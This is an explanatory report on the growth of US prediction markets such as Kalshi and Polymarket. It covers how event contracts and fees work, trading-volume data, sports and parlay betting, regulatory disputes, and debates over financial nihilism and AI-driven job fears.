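# Prediction markets, speculative betting and the belief that the economy is zero-sum

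## How prediction markets work and the four explanations for their growth

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a real-world event. The standard contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Contracts can cover elections, inflation figures, football matches or the day a ski resort opens.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) traces prediction markets to a computer network at the University of Iowa, where people traded on the 1988 US presidential election. Legal limits kept such markets small in the United States until November 2020, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) licensed a start-up called Kalshi to run one without a cap on stakes. The CFTC regulates derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Kalshi added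 sports in January 2025. Its main rival, Polymarket, runs a crypto-based exchange offshore and a smaller one under CFTC rules for US customers.

Trading has since grown very fast, as have crypto, stock options and sports betting. One explanation is that many people, especially young adults, have come to see the economy as zero-sum and to believe that saving and work no longer pay. The others are that people want insurance, that betting has become easier, and that people enjoy it. Telling these explanations apart requires some idea of what customers of these exchanges are buying.

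### One contract from listing to payout

To offer a contract that pays if a certain ski resort opens before 22 November, an exchange writes down the event, the deadline and the source that will decide the outcome. It then certifies to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law, and lists it. Before 2000, an exchange needed prior approval, and the CFTC asked whether people would use the contract for hedging or for setting prices "on more than an occasional basis", according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) notes that trading can now begin before the CFTC has finished a review.

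The first customer doubts that the resort will open in time, and posts an offer to buy 100 "No" contracts at 38 cents each. This customer is the maker, the side that posts an offer and waits. The exchange shows the same offer to everyone else as a chance to buy "Yes" at 62 cents, because the two sides must together put up 1 dollar for each pair of contracts. A second customer, the taker, accepts the offer. The taker pays 62 dollars, the maker pays 38, and the exchange holds the 100 dollars until the outcome is known. In everyday language, the maker has sold "Yes" at 62 cents. Neither side can lose more than the cash it has already put into the trade, as Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* explains.

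This differs from a sportsbook, where the company sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet. Kalshi emphasizes this difference and describes its customers as betting against each other. That is accurate, but the other customer may be a trading firm with automated pricing and a faster data feed. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026) names Susquehanna and Jump Trading among these professional market makers and notes that Kalshi has an affiliated trading team. Market makers on Kalshi typically hold their positions until the event is decided, whereas professional dealers on the stock market try to buy and resell within moments. Kalshi's market makers can therefore win or lose the full difference between the price and the final payout, according to *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026).

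Then there is the fee. Kalshi filed a schedule with the regulator that sets the taker's fee by formula:

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent,

where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. For 100 contracts at 62 cents this gives 0.07 × 100 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 1.65 dollars after rounding. Makers once paid nothing. By September 2026, according to the comparison of fees by InGame (2026), a trade publication, they paid a quarter of the taker's rate, which comes to 42 cents here.

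The taker can sell before November. If heavy snow raises the price to 75 cents, selling earns 13 cents a contract, minus a second fee. Otherwise the taker holds the contract until settlement, when the exchange checks the outcome against the terms and pays 1 dollar for each winning contract. Kalshi charges no settlement fee. The payout can come some time after the event. Robinhood's *What are event contracts?* gives the example of a presidential election, in which people vote in November and officials typically certify the result in January.

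| Outcome | Taker (100 Yes at 62 cents) | Maker (100 No at 38 cents) | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resort opens in time | +$36.35 | −$38.42 | +$2.07 |
| Resort opens late | −$63.65 | +$61.58 | +$2.07 |

### Why 62 cents reads as 62 per cent

If the resort has a 62 per cent chance of opening in time, a Yes contract pays 62 cents on average (0.62 × 1 dollar + 0.38 × 0), so neither side has an advantage at that price. Now suppose some traders have good reason to think that the chance is 70 per cent. They expect to make 8 cents on each contract before fees, so they buy, which pushes the price up until they no longer expect a profit. The whole case for treating the price as a forecast rests on this process, which depends on people trading on good information in large enough amounts.

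The price is also a slightly rough measure of probability. After fees, the taker above profits on average only if the true chance is higher than 63.65 per cent, and the maker only if it is lower than 61.58. The two sides' offers also differ, by a gap called the spread. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a Kalshi contract on whether US inflation for April 2025 would exceed 0.3 per cent. Six days before the announcement, a Yes cost 32 cents and a No cost 72, which adds up to 1.04 dollars. The website displayed 28 per cent, because it reports the price of the last trade. Buying a Yes would have cost four cents more than that.

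Two people who agree on the odds and care only about expected profit have no reason to make this trade, because the fees leave them jointly poorer. If they trade anyway, either they disagree about the odds, in which case at least one of them is wrong, or at least one of them wants something other than expected profit.

### Where the winnings come from

A game is zero-sum if total gains equal total losses, negative-sum if gains are smaller than losses, and positive-sum if they are larger. An event contract is zero-sum before fees and negative-sum after them. For example, on ForecastEx, an exchange that the broker Interactive Brokers offers to its customers, a Yes and a No contract together cost 1.01 dollars and pay back 1 dollar. A flat fee takes a larger share of the stake when the contract's price is lower. Robinhood charges 2 cents a contract, which is about 2 per cent of the stake on a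 95-cent favourite and 40 per cent on a 5-cent long shot. Some exchanges pay interest on balances, which reduces the loss, though a savings account can pay interest too.

A share in a firm differs from an event contract because the firm makes and sells things, and it can pay its profits out as dividends or invest them to earn more. All its shareholders can gain over the years without a loser on the other side. An event contract has no productive business behind it. Fidelity tells its brokerage customers that the contract's value depends on whether the outcome occurs. Every dollar a winner collects beyond the original stake comes from whoever held the other side. But firms sometimes fail, and two day traders who swap a share within an hour are playing a nearly zero-sum game.

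A trade can be negative-sum in dollars and still be sensible, as buying fire insurance is. People who don't trade may also benefit from the prices, which they can read for free. The negative sum is a fact about a financial product, separate from the belief that the economy as a whole is zero-sum. That belief is an opinion about wages, housing and wealth, which may be mistaken, and plenty of people could trade event contracts without holding it.

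### Four explanations and what each predicts

**People hedge real risks.** Hedging means taking a position that pays when one's own income or assets suffer. Speculation means taking a position to profit from predicting the outcome correctly. An airline that locks in the price of jet fuel is hedging, and a trader who bets that fuel will get cheaper is speculating. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule, justifies these markets partly on the grounds that they let people hedge weather, politics and other risks that no older instrument covers. Gerlacher and Cohen give the example of a company that fears higher taxes under a Democratic Congress and buys contracts on a Democratic victory. Gouker (2026), in *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge*, reproduces a marketing message about a real counterpart to the ski resort, a property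 manager in Big Sky, Montana, who bought No on an opening before 22 November so that a late start would pay him something for lost bookings.

If hedging drives the growth, customers should be people who stand to lose from an event, and they should hold the contract that pays if it happens. The contracts should concern rents, weather, interest rates or laws. Sport would matter mainly to those whose income depends on it, such as the owner of a hotel near a stadium. Hedgers should buy more when they could lose more, and stop when the exposure ends, whether or not the last contract paid. They should also care about basis risk, the chance that a hedge fails to pay when the loss it was bought for occurs. The Big Sky manager would lose both the price of the contract and the income from guests if the lifts opened on time but the guests stayed away. Gouker (2026) reports in *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand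 Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* that Kalshi has drafted plans for contracts that users could request for the weather at a chosen place and hour. These would fit private risks much more closely, so if there is a large hidden demand for hedging, people ought to buy them.

**They have lost faith in saving and building.** On this account, many people no longer believe that a steady job and regular saving will buy them a house or a secure life, an outlook commentators call financial nihilism. If saving seems unlikely to get them there, a small chance of a large sum can look better than a safe gain too small to change their lives (a formal model of this reasoning comes later). For this explanation to hold, people must have become gloomier about their prospects, and that gloom must push them towards long shots. The second condition does not necessarily follow from the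 first, since someone who sees life as a contest for a fixed prize might simply work harder to win it.

If this explanation is right, the bettors should be people with blocked prospects, such as renters who have given up on buying a home, and they should bet more than people of similar age and income who remain hopeful. They should favour cheap contracts with payouts that are large relative to their savings, and have no use for a 95-cent contract. They should also move easily between event contracts, crypto and options, since all of these offer long odds. They should stop when their prospects improve, or when a win is big enough to pay for the thing they wanted. Their pessimism must also come before the betting, because a person who has lost a year's savings on an app may well turn pessimistic afterwards.

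**Access became easier.** This explanation doesn't require any change in people's beliefs or tastes. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that event contracts are open to customers from age 18, while legal sports betting generally starts at 21, and that the exchanges reach people in Texas, California and nine other states without legal sports betting. Brokers such as Robinhood now offer the contracts in the same app as shares.

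If easier access explains the growth, betting should jump where a barrier falls: at the 18th birthday, in states without sportsbooks, and in the weeks after a broker adds the product. People should mostly bet on whatever was previously out of reach, and stop or cut back when a barrier returns. Two recent changes could test this. Dawson (2026), in *Kalshi introduces new monthly deposit limit for young adult traders*, reports a cap on deposits for customers aged 18 to 20. If access matters, their deposits should drop while those of 21-year-olds hold steady. Kalshi was also pausing in Utah in November, according to Gouker (2026), in *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*, which allows a similar comparison with neighbouring states. Access alone cannot explain why people wanted to bet.

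**Betting is fun.** A stake makes a match more exciting, and bettors accept their losses as the price of entertainment. Gouker and Ramsey (2026) write in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing* that "most people just wanna gamble", and argue that marketing and ease of use have beaten better prices throughout the history of online sports betting. If this explains the growth, the bettors should be sports fans and people who already gamble. They should make small, frequent bets close to the start of events they are watching, or during them, and pay little attention to fees. They should stop when the season ends, their entertainment budget runs out or they get bored. Compulsive gamblers are the exception, because losses lead them to bet more.

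Combination contracts, also called parlays, pay only if several events all happen. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*, argues that demand for them comes from customers who want a small stake at long odds, which reflects a taste for betting and has little to do with hedging. The point about hedging seems right, because a business with several risks wants to be paid when any one of them strikes, not only when all of them do. But a person who sees no hope in saving would also look for long odds, so demand for parlays cannot separate the second explanation from the fourth. Separating them would require knowing how large the stakes are relative to the bettor's savings and what happens after a big win.

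Garcia (2026) interviewed two customers for *Prediction markets have made betting easier than ever*. One, in Indiana, downloaded Kalshi two days after turning 18. He first bet on a film's review score, then moved on to baseball, and lost over 2,000 dollars in six months. The other, aged 21, started after seeing an Instagram advert, with about 20,000 dollars in savings. He lost money on the 2024 election, bet on the weather and the hourly price of Bitcoin to win it back, and ended about 10,000 dollars down. Neither was hedging. The second man was studying programming and had saved a fair amount, so he does not seem to have given up on work and thrift. However, a reporter chose these two people for a story about losses, so their cases cannot show what is typical.

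The four explanations can all be partly true because they apply to different customers, and easier access lets hedgers, pessimists and sports fans all take part. They can also apply to the same person at different times. Someone might sign up because it is easy, stay because it is fun, and start betting on long shots only after their savings run out.

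## Trading records: how much is bet and on what

Exchanges publish their trades, so anyone can add up the contracts people bought to see what they bet on and how fast the betting has grown. The totals don't include customers' names, ages or bank balances. They help explain the betting only where the four explanations predict that people will bet on different contracts.

### From a licence to a mass market

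Kalshi's licence alone brought it few customers. In July 2024, almost four years after the CFTC granted it, Kalshi and Polymarket together handled about $0.8 billion a month. A federal appeals court cleared the way for election contracts that autumn, and by 1 November Americans had bet more than $123 million on the presidential race through Kalshi, according to Axios' *Americans bet millions on presidential race* (2024). Sports contracts followed in early 2025. By then, court rulings and a change of administration had loosened the federal rules, according to *Sports dominate prediction markets*, an article by CEI, a free-market think tank.

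Polymarket took longer to reach Americans legally. The CFTC fined it $1.4 million in January 2022 for running an unregistered market, according to Everything-PR News' *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026). In July 2025 it agreed to buy QCEX, a licensed exchange, for $112 million, and that November an amended CFTC order let brokers connect US customers to Polymarket.

The table gives the combined monthly notional volume of these markets, which counts every contract at the $1 it could pay. The rows through August 2026 use data from The Block, a firm that tracks crypto and prediction markets. Radde (2026) published most of these figures for the Pew Research Center in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*. The last two rows come from a separate count by the investment firm a16z crypto, so the change from August to September is approximate.

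| Month | Notional volume |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | $0.8 billion |
| November 2024 | $4.7 billion |
| April 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| April 2026 | about $24 billion |
| July 2026 | $53 billion |
| August 2026 | $45.3 billion |
| September 2026 | about $78 billion |
| October 2026 | $123.6 billion |

Monthly volume rose fivefold between September and October 2024 and fell back to $1.7 billion by February 2025. The legal opening coincided with the election, so it is unclear from those months how much of the surge came from easier access. The effect of access is clearer for sports contracts, and it was slow to appear. The monthly total stayed below $2 billion from February to May 2025.

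Legal permission made the growth in trading possible, but the sporting calendar explains much of its timing. Monthly volume began to climb steeply with the American football season in autumn 2025, rising from less than $5 billion in September to about $24 billion the following April, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. The football World Cup followed, from 11 June to 19 July, and Kalshi's market on the final alone drew about $1.9 billion, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026). In August, monthly volume fell for the first time in a year, by 14.5 per cent, according to Shift Markets' *The Prediction Markets Brief* (2026).

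The October figure comes from a post that a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published on 5 November. According to the summary in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), volume was 58 per cent higher than in September and larger than in all of 2024 and 2025 combined.

Kalshi appears to account for most of that total. The text of the Everything-PR article gives $98.15 billion for Kalshi and $14.77 billion for Polymarket's US exchange, both from the tracker DeFi Rate, although its headline could suggest the reverse by putting Polymarket and the larger figure first. Other data support the text. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) gives Kalshi 80.5 per cent of trading in a week of late September, and $98.15 billion is 79 per cent of the October total. The $11 billion or so left after both companies'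 figures would cover Polymarket's offshore exchange and smaller rivals, but this estimate is rough because it subtracts one tracker's figures from another's. Kalshi's volume a year earlier was $4.4 billion, according to The Block's *Polymarket activity rebounds to new highs while Kalshi dominates in volume* (2025), so it grew about 22-fold in twelve months.

### What the headline figure counts

The trackers count each contract as $1 of volume, because it could pay $1. A customer who spends $50 on contracts at 5 cents each buys 1,000 of them, which the trackers record as $1,000 of volume. If the customer spends the same $50 on contracts at 50 cents each, the trackers record $100.

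Combination contracts further widen the gap between trading volume and the money customers stake, because they are usually cheap. In an example from Sports Illustrated's *Kalshi Just Hit a Record $14.8 Billion in April*, a customer stakes $1 on a parlay for the chance to collect $99. That adds $100 to Kalshi's volume, but a sportsbook would add $1 to its handle, the total amount that customers stake.

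According to Pew Research Center, The Block counts the contracts that takers trade and values each at $1. Counting only takers avoids recording both sides of the same trade. Alongside the $123.6 billion total, the a16z post reports that traders paid $22.7 billion in cash for contracts, more than the $20.9 billion they paid in all of 2025. The average contract therefore cost about 18 cents for each dollar it could return.

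Notional volume rose 58 per cent from September to October, but cash rose only 25 per cent, which implies an average price of about 23 cents in September. Roughly half of October's growth in notional volume therefore came from customers buying cheaper contracts with longer odds, and the other half from customers betting more money. The loss-of-faith explanation predicts a shift to long shots, but parlay betting in the new football season would also produce one.

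Even the cash figure is larger than the amount customers leave at risk, because someone who buys a contract in the morning and sells it in the afternoon adds to the total without bringing in new money. The cash figure is also far larger than customers' combined losses, since all the money except the fees goes back to one customer or another. Fees were $647 million in October, about 2.9 cents per dollar paid.

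October's 644 million trades had an average cash outlay of about $35. Open interest, the value of contracts still awaiting an outcome, reached $3.1 billion. With about $4 billion of notional volume a day, a typical dollar of open interest lasts a day or so before someone sells the contract or it settles. These averages are only a rough guide, because an exchange may fill one large order in many small pieces and an election contract can stay open for years. Still, holding a contract for about a day fits a bet on that night's match better than a hedge against a bad season or a change in tax law.

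Estimates of growth depend heavily on the data source. The Information, a technology news outlet, uses data from the firm Artemis that put the two markets' volume at $151 million in March 2025. The Block's figure for the same month is $1.7 billion. About a year later the figures were much closer, at around $20 billion a month from Artemis and $24 billion from The Block. The markets therefore grew about 130-fold by Artemis's data and about 14-fold by The Block's. Recent totals are safer to quote than growth multiples, but they also change. The Block first reported $50.6 billion for July, and by September its data showed $53 billion for that month.

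### Sports, parlays and everything else

Between July 2024 and April 2026, three topics made up about 90% of trading on both platforms, according to the Pew Research Center. The Polymarket column covers only the offshore exchange.

| Topic | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 39% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 7% | 20% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% |

"Everything else" includes the weather, economic statistics and "mention markets", where people bet on which words a public figure will use in a speech. Many of the contracts that would be useful for hedging, such as those on storms, interest rates or rents, are in that last row. A firm could also hedge with a contract on an election or the price of Bitcoin, so hedging could make up more of the trading than that row does. But even if all of Kalshi's non-sports trading were hedging, it would be only a fifth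 of the total.

Two-year averages also hide how quickly the mix changed. In October and November 2024, before Kalshi offered sports contracts, politics made up 90 per cent of its volume. By the college basketball championship the next spring, sports made up more than 90 per cent, according to SGI Europe, a trade publication on the sports business.

Sport accounts for more of Kalshi's trading than its category labels suggest. SGI Europe found $73.9 billion of sports contracts in Kalshi's public data up to 15 June 2026, or 66 per cent of a lifetime total of about $112 billion. Another $20.9 billion was labelled "Exotics". SGI Europe checked the contract types in that category and found only sports parlays and similar combinations. Including them raises the share of sport to 85 per cent.

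Parlays account for much of the recent growth. Kalshi introduced them in late September 2025, and for eleven weeks they stayed below 5 per cent of its sports volume. They passed 20 per cent the following March (Legal Sports Report, *Kalshi parlay volume surges but sports prediction economics still lag sportsbooks*). In the third quarter of 2026, parlays were involved in about $68 billion, or 48 per cent, of the roughly $142 billion Kalshi handled (Gouker 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, Event Horizon newsletter). On the first full weekend of the professional football season, the share was 61 per cent (Ramsey and Gouker 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*).

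A parlay's low price inflates its share of notional volume. If the average parlay in that quarter had cost 10 cents and the average ordinary contract 40, customers would have paid $6.8 billion for parlays and $29.6 billion for everything else. Parlays would then make up 19 per cent of the money paid, compared with 48 per cent of notional volume. These prices are illustrative, but any realistic prices would lower the share.

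The events inside the parlays are better evidence of motive. Kalshi built one type of parlay to combine sports with crypto, politics and economics. The newsletter Predicted, in *How big is Kalshi's combo parlay market really*, looked at 135,426 open parlays from May 2026 and found that 99.89 per cent of the individual events in them were sports. Someone who wanted only a small chance at a large sum could get it just as well by combining bets on Bitcoin and an inflation report. Customers almost never did this, which suggests that they were betting for entertainment. But Kalshi's app may steer people to sports combinations, and a football fan can also be pessimistic about saving.

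Weekly trading on everything other than sport also grew, from about $200 million in July 2025 to $3.6 billion during the World Cup, according to a16z crypto's *Prediction markets just posted their third straight record-setting week*. Robinhood seems to have had similar growth. Its finance chief said that non-sports contracts made up about 30 per cent of its customers' trading in the third quarter, up from 15 per cent in the second.

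That doubling is weak evidence that traders' tastes changed. The second quarter included June, still Robinhood's busiest month for event contracts because of the World Cup. Fintech Brainfood, a newsletter, reports that World Cup markets made up 97 per cent of Robinhood's open interest that month. When a tournament that size ends, the share of other contracts rises even if nobody trades more of them. The 30 per cent non-sports share also combines very different bets, such as those on Bitcoin's price in the next hour and on interest rates.

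Robinhood's total also bears on the access explanation. Its customers traded $16.4 billion in the quarter, equal to about 12 per cent of Kalshi's volume, and some of that trading went through other exchanges. Gouker notes that Kalshi used to depend heavily on Robinhood's customers and no longer does. Offering event contracts in a broker's app may have introduced people to them, but most of the trading on Kalshi now comes through other routes.

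### Elections

Elections made prediction markets famous but now account for very little of their trading. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, added up the trading on each round of US elections from July 2024 to 4 November 2026.

| Election year | Total | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8.5 billion | President, $8.0 billion |
| 2025 | $0.9 billion | State and local races other than governor, $0.8 billion |
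| 2026 | $2.7 billion | Congress, $1.9 billion |
| 2028, so far | $3.1 billion | President, nearly all |

The 2024 total is too low because the data begin in July of that year and miss the primaries. The 2028 total probably overstates the money involved, because each contract counts as $1 whatever its price. Two years before a presidential election, the field is crowded and most candidates' contracts cost a few cents.

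Politics cannot have contributed much to October's record, even though Basis Desk attributes it to heavy trading in political, economic and cultural markets. If all of the trading on the 2026 elections had taken place in October, it would still have come to only about 2 per cent of that month's volume. The midterms also drew less than a third as much trading as the 2024 elections, although the exchanges had grown enormously in between. Public excitement might shrink by two-thirds in a midterm year, but a business's need to hedge against changes in taxes or regulation would not, because it still matters who controls Congress.

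### Beside sportsbooks and crypto

Legal US sportsbooks took about $14 billion a month in bets in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. The $24 billion traded on two prediction markets in April 2026 is not directly comparable, because it is measured differently. EKG, a gambling research firm, recounted the trades in a way that resembles the sportsbooks' handle. Its *Prediction Markets Monitor* (2026) puts US sports prediction markets at $5.6 billion in June 2026, a record at the time. Blask, a gambling data company, puts Kalshi's notional volume for the same month at $31 billion, about 85 per cent of it sports. EKG's count covers only the United States, but most of the gap between the EKG and Blask figures comes from the method.

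So at the height of the World Cup, the new markets were about two-fifths the size of the sportsbooks in an average month. That fits a Bloomberg estimate, reported by Fintech Brainfood, that prediction markets took 27 per cent of all US sports betting during the tournament. Kalshi and Polymarket also accounted for 73.5 per cent of new installations of sports betting apps in the first half of June, against 13.7 per cent for DraftKings and 8.9 per cent for FanDuel, the two big online sportsbooks.

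By October, the cash paid on prediction markets had reached $22.7 billion, more than the sportsbooks' monthly average of the year before. That total covers worldwide trading on every topic and includes contracts that people bought and resold. The American Gaming Association estimated that Americans bet $23.1 billion on the 2024 Super Bowl alone.

The Information reported in 2026 that crypto trading had sunk to its lowest level since January 2024, with Bitcoin at half its peak price of the previous October, while volume on Kalshi and Polymarket soared. Pessimists moving from one long shot to the next would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if falling prices put people off crypto while an unrelated group of sports fans signed up to Kalshi. Telling these explanations apart requires records that follow the same person from one app to another, because market totals don't show who moved.

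### The CFTC against the states

It is legally unsettled whether a contract on a football match is a financial product or a bet. States license gambling, while the CFTC holds that event contracts are derivatives and that it alone may regulate the exchanges. Over a dozen state regulators have accused Kalshi and Polymarket of running unlicensed gambling businesses, according to The Block. The Pew Research Center reports that lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to regulate the markets, and that the CFTC has sued several states to block state regulation.

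Federal policy has reversed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows the CFTC to block contracts that involve terrorism, war, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2024 the agency proposed banning gaming contracts outright. Its new chairman, Michael Selig, had that proposal withdrawn in February 2026, according to K&L Gates, and the CFTC then drafted a far more permissive rule.

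The new draft defines gaming as an activity with rules that people take part in for recreation or to entertain others, and whose measurable outcomes depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. A contract on how many touchdowns a player scores involves gaming, by the CFTC's example, but one on how many people attend the match does not, because attendance depends on ticket sales. Elections also fall outside the definition. The CFTC could review a contract that involves gaming but would not ban it automatically. It would weigh the contract's usefulness for hedging and for information against risks such as manipulation. The draft rejects the older test of whether a contract serves an economic purpose. During a review, the CFTC could ask an exchange to suspend trading, but the exchange could refuse.

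The CFTC is in a slightly awkward position because it wants sole control over contracts that its own draft rule describes as involving gaming, a subject Congress has largely left to the states. K&L Gates, a law firm, says it is unclear whether the Dodd-Frank Act gives the agency power over all of these contracts, and expects the uncertainty to last until Congress or the Supreme Court settles the matter. Neither had done so by late August, when at least 21 bills were before Congress and none had got out of committee. Public comment on the draft rule closed on 27 July, and the CFTC was still considering the rule.

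Disputes and the number of exchanges both keep growing. Kalshi faced criminal charges in Utah by late October, according to Gouker, who also noted a report that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into US customers' access to Polymarket. The CFTC has licensed 12 new exchanges since the start of 2025, and by August another 14 applicants were waiting. Professional sports leagues, once wary of any link to gambling, have begun to cooperate. Major League Baseball signed an agreement with the CFTC in March to share information, although the National Football League still wants a minimum age of 21 for sports contracts.

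If the courts side with the states, most customers aged 18 to 20 and everyone in the eleven states without legal sports betting could lose access to sports contracts. These contracts make up more than four-fifths of trading on Kalshi.

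## Arguments and theory: why a closed-off future might make people gamble

Trading totals show what people buy, but not why. The claim that they buy out of despair comes from essayists and podcasters, who have offered several versions of it and disagree about what has gone wrong.

### Financial nihilism

The term comes from Demetri Kofinas, who hosts a podcast about markets. Grant Williams, another markets podcaster, recalls hearing the idea from him in January 2020. Kofinas (2021) later released a long conversation with Williams as *Financial Nihilism, Narrative Investing, & the Hyperreality of Markets*. Kofinas originally applied the term to prices, which he thought had lost any connection with what an asset was or did.

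Since then the phrase has come to describe people's prospects. The World Economic Forum's *Rational gamblers* (2026) uses it to mean a feeling that the economy no longer rewards people who are careful and plan ahead. Travis Kling, who runs a crypto hedge fund, made the case in an essay for the finance website Epsilon Theory. By his figures, a typical American home cost about 4.5 times a typical household's income when baby boomers were buying, 5.5 times when millennials started to buy, and 7.5 times after the pandemic. He argues that wages can't close that gap, so people look for anything that might pay ten or fifty to one, such as parlays, crypto, or stock options that expire on the day they are bought. Kling's fund benefits when people buy crypto, and his essay predicts that they will buy a lot more of it.

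The housing ratio is Kling's best evidence. Several of his other charts show each group's share of the nation's wealth or real estate. When their youngest members turned 25, baby boomers had 20 per cent of household wealth, Generation X had 8 per cent and millennials had 5 per cent. Shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a chart of shares makes any economy look zero-sum. By Kling's own figures, total household wealth grew about sevenfold between 1989 and 2023, before adjusting for inflation, so a family whose share stayed the same had about seven times as many dollars by the end.

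A person's share of total income matters for buying things in short supply. Where towns allow few new houses, the richest buyers set the price, and a renter can earn more every year and still get further from being able to buy one. Someone who mainly wants a house there has some reason to see the economy as zero-sum, at least when it comes to housing.

### Scanlon's version

Fortune (2026) calls this idea "economic nihilism" and credits Kyla Scanlon, an economic commentator in her twenties, with making it famous. In a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in *Prediction markets can take bets on outlandish events* (Ma, 2026), she argues that as the usual routes to a good life narrow, people turn to the few places where they still see a chance of a large gain.

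Kyla Scanlon writes in *Gen Z and the End of Predictable Progress* that baby boomers could follow a rough formula of a steady career, a house that gained value and retirement savings. The formula failed many of them, and she notes that 43 per cent have no retirement savings, but it was fairly predictable. Gen Z, born from about 1997 to 2012, needs 14 years on average to save a down payment, twice as long as the boomers did. Many also doubt that careers will survive AI, and see strangers earn a year's pay from one viral video.

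Scanlon thinks young people respond by moving to the extremes. Her "safety seekers" avoid college debt and learn a trade, and her "digital gamblers" stake their future on crypto, online fame or an AI start-up. She considers both choices rational, and admits she leaves out the many people in between to make her point.

The safety seekers complicate any simple claim that despair leads to betting, because the same gloomy outlook prompts one person to train as a plumber and another to buy crypto. An explanation of gambling has to account for which of them will gamble. Scanlon also reports that Gen Z makes up 17 per cent of crypto buyers and millennials 76 per cent, which fits rather badly with a story about Gen Z.

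Kyla Scanlon doesn't attribute everything to despair. Her *Gamblemerica* examines how legal sports betting and its apps changed young people's attitude to risk. She also doesn't recommend giving up on saving. *The Gen Z whisperer on the economy puts $50 in the S&P* (Ma, 2025) reports that Scanlon invests 50 dollars in the stock market every month and warns that financial nihilism leads her generation into credit card debt.

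### Despair as a cause, and betting as a waste

Critics of prediction markets often claim both that despair makes people bet and that betting takes money, time or talent away from building things. Either claim could be true without the other. People in a cheerful country could still lose their savings betting on football, and despair could lead people to bet only a few dollars a week and lose very little.

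In *The Explosive Growth of Prediction Markets*, an article for the left-wing magazine In These Times, Thier attributes the markets' growth mostly to despair. She argues that inequality, weak job growth and rising loan delinquencies have left young adults open to anything that promises a shortcut, and that the apps and trading firms profit from their desperation.

Monthly trading grew about thirtyfold between July 2024 and April 2026. None of the hardships Thier lists grew nearly that fast, and the housing costs that worry Kling built up over decades. Slow decline could have created a large group of people ready to gamble, but something faster has to explain why they all began trading in 2025. Thier herself points to one possible cause, deregulation under President Trump.

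The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argues that prediction markets are wasteful because they only move existing wealth around, without adding new knowledge that makes industries more productive. It draws on the innovation research that won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, which attributes growth to such knowledge. The newspaper describes bettors as spectators who wager on the game instead of playing it, and contrasts them with shareholders, who buy into the country's economy.

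That test is too strict, because a concert doesn't raise productivity in other industries either. The comparison with shares also needs care, because most people who buy a share buy it from another investor, and the company receives none of the money directly.

A lost bet passes money to someone else, so it reduces investment only if the loser would have invested the money and the winner doesn't. Someone who bets $30 instead of going to the cinema has swapped one entertainment for another. The clearer cost is the work of the people who run, advertise and trade on these markets. Exchanges collected $647 million in fees in October, which roughly indicates this cost, though some of that is profit and it excludes what trading firms pay their staff.

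The evidence that prediction markets are drawing talented people away from productive work is weak. Futurism's *Prediction Markets Are Sucking Huge Numbers of Young People Into Gambling* mentions a 25-year-old risk analyst who quit his job to bet full time, and another who founded a company to trade on prediction markets and lost about $100,000 on the Super Bowl. Two cases can't show a trend, and a financial risk analyst may not have been producing much before.

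The case is stronger for young people's savings. Paris Woods, a financial educator interviewed by Fortune (2026), says that 18 is the most important age to start building wealth. At a return of 5 per cent a year, 2,000 dollars saved at 18 becomes nearly 20,000 by 65, so a teenager who loses 2,000 dollars on an app gives up that larger sum if he would otherwise have saved the money.

The Stanford Review is less definite about the cause, suggesting that bettors either see no productive use for their money or find gambling easier. It ends by calling the markets a symptom of a deeper problem. If that's right, closing them would do little to get people to build things.

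### The fear of a permanent underclass

Many people who work in AI believe in a starker version of the closed-off future, according to a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun that is quoted at length in City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*. They think people have only a few years left to build wealth. After that, they expect machines to do all the work, the rich to own the machines, and everyone else to be unemployable and live on welfare, with no way up. Sun adds that most economists and AI experts don't expect this. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, make the related argument that AI threatens the idea of advancement by merit.

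A deadline limits how much a person can save. Someone who puts away 1,000 dollars a month will have 60,000 after five years, before interest. If they are convinced they need a million by then, saving cannot get them there, but a long-shot bet might. The same belief can instead lead people to work harder. Those who hold it often urge one another to earn as much as possible while they can, frequently by taking a job at an AI company.

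City Journal argues that no permanent underclass is coming, because human wants have no limit and workers displaced by machines will find other tasks, as they did after earlier inventions. It adds that the skilled office workers most exposed to AI are also the ones who change jobs most easily. It warns that panic could lead politicians to pay people not to work, which would create the underclass they wanted to prevent.

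The disagreement is about whether machines will also do the new jobs. Earlier inventions replaced people in some tasks and made them better at others. The pessimists in Sun's essay imagine machines that can do whatever work people turn to next, and we can't tell from the history of aeroplanes and printing presses whether that will happen.

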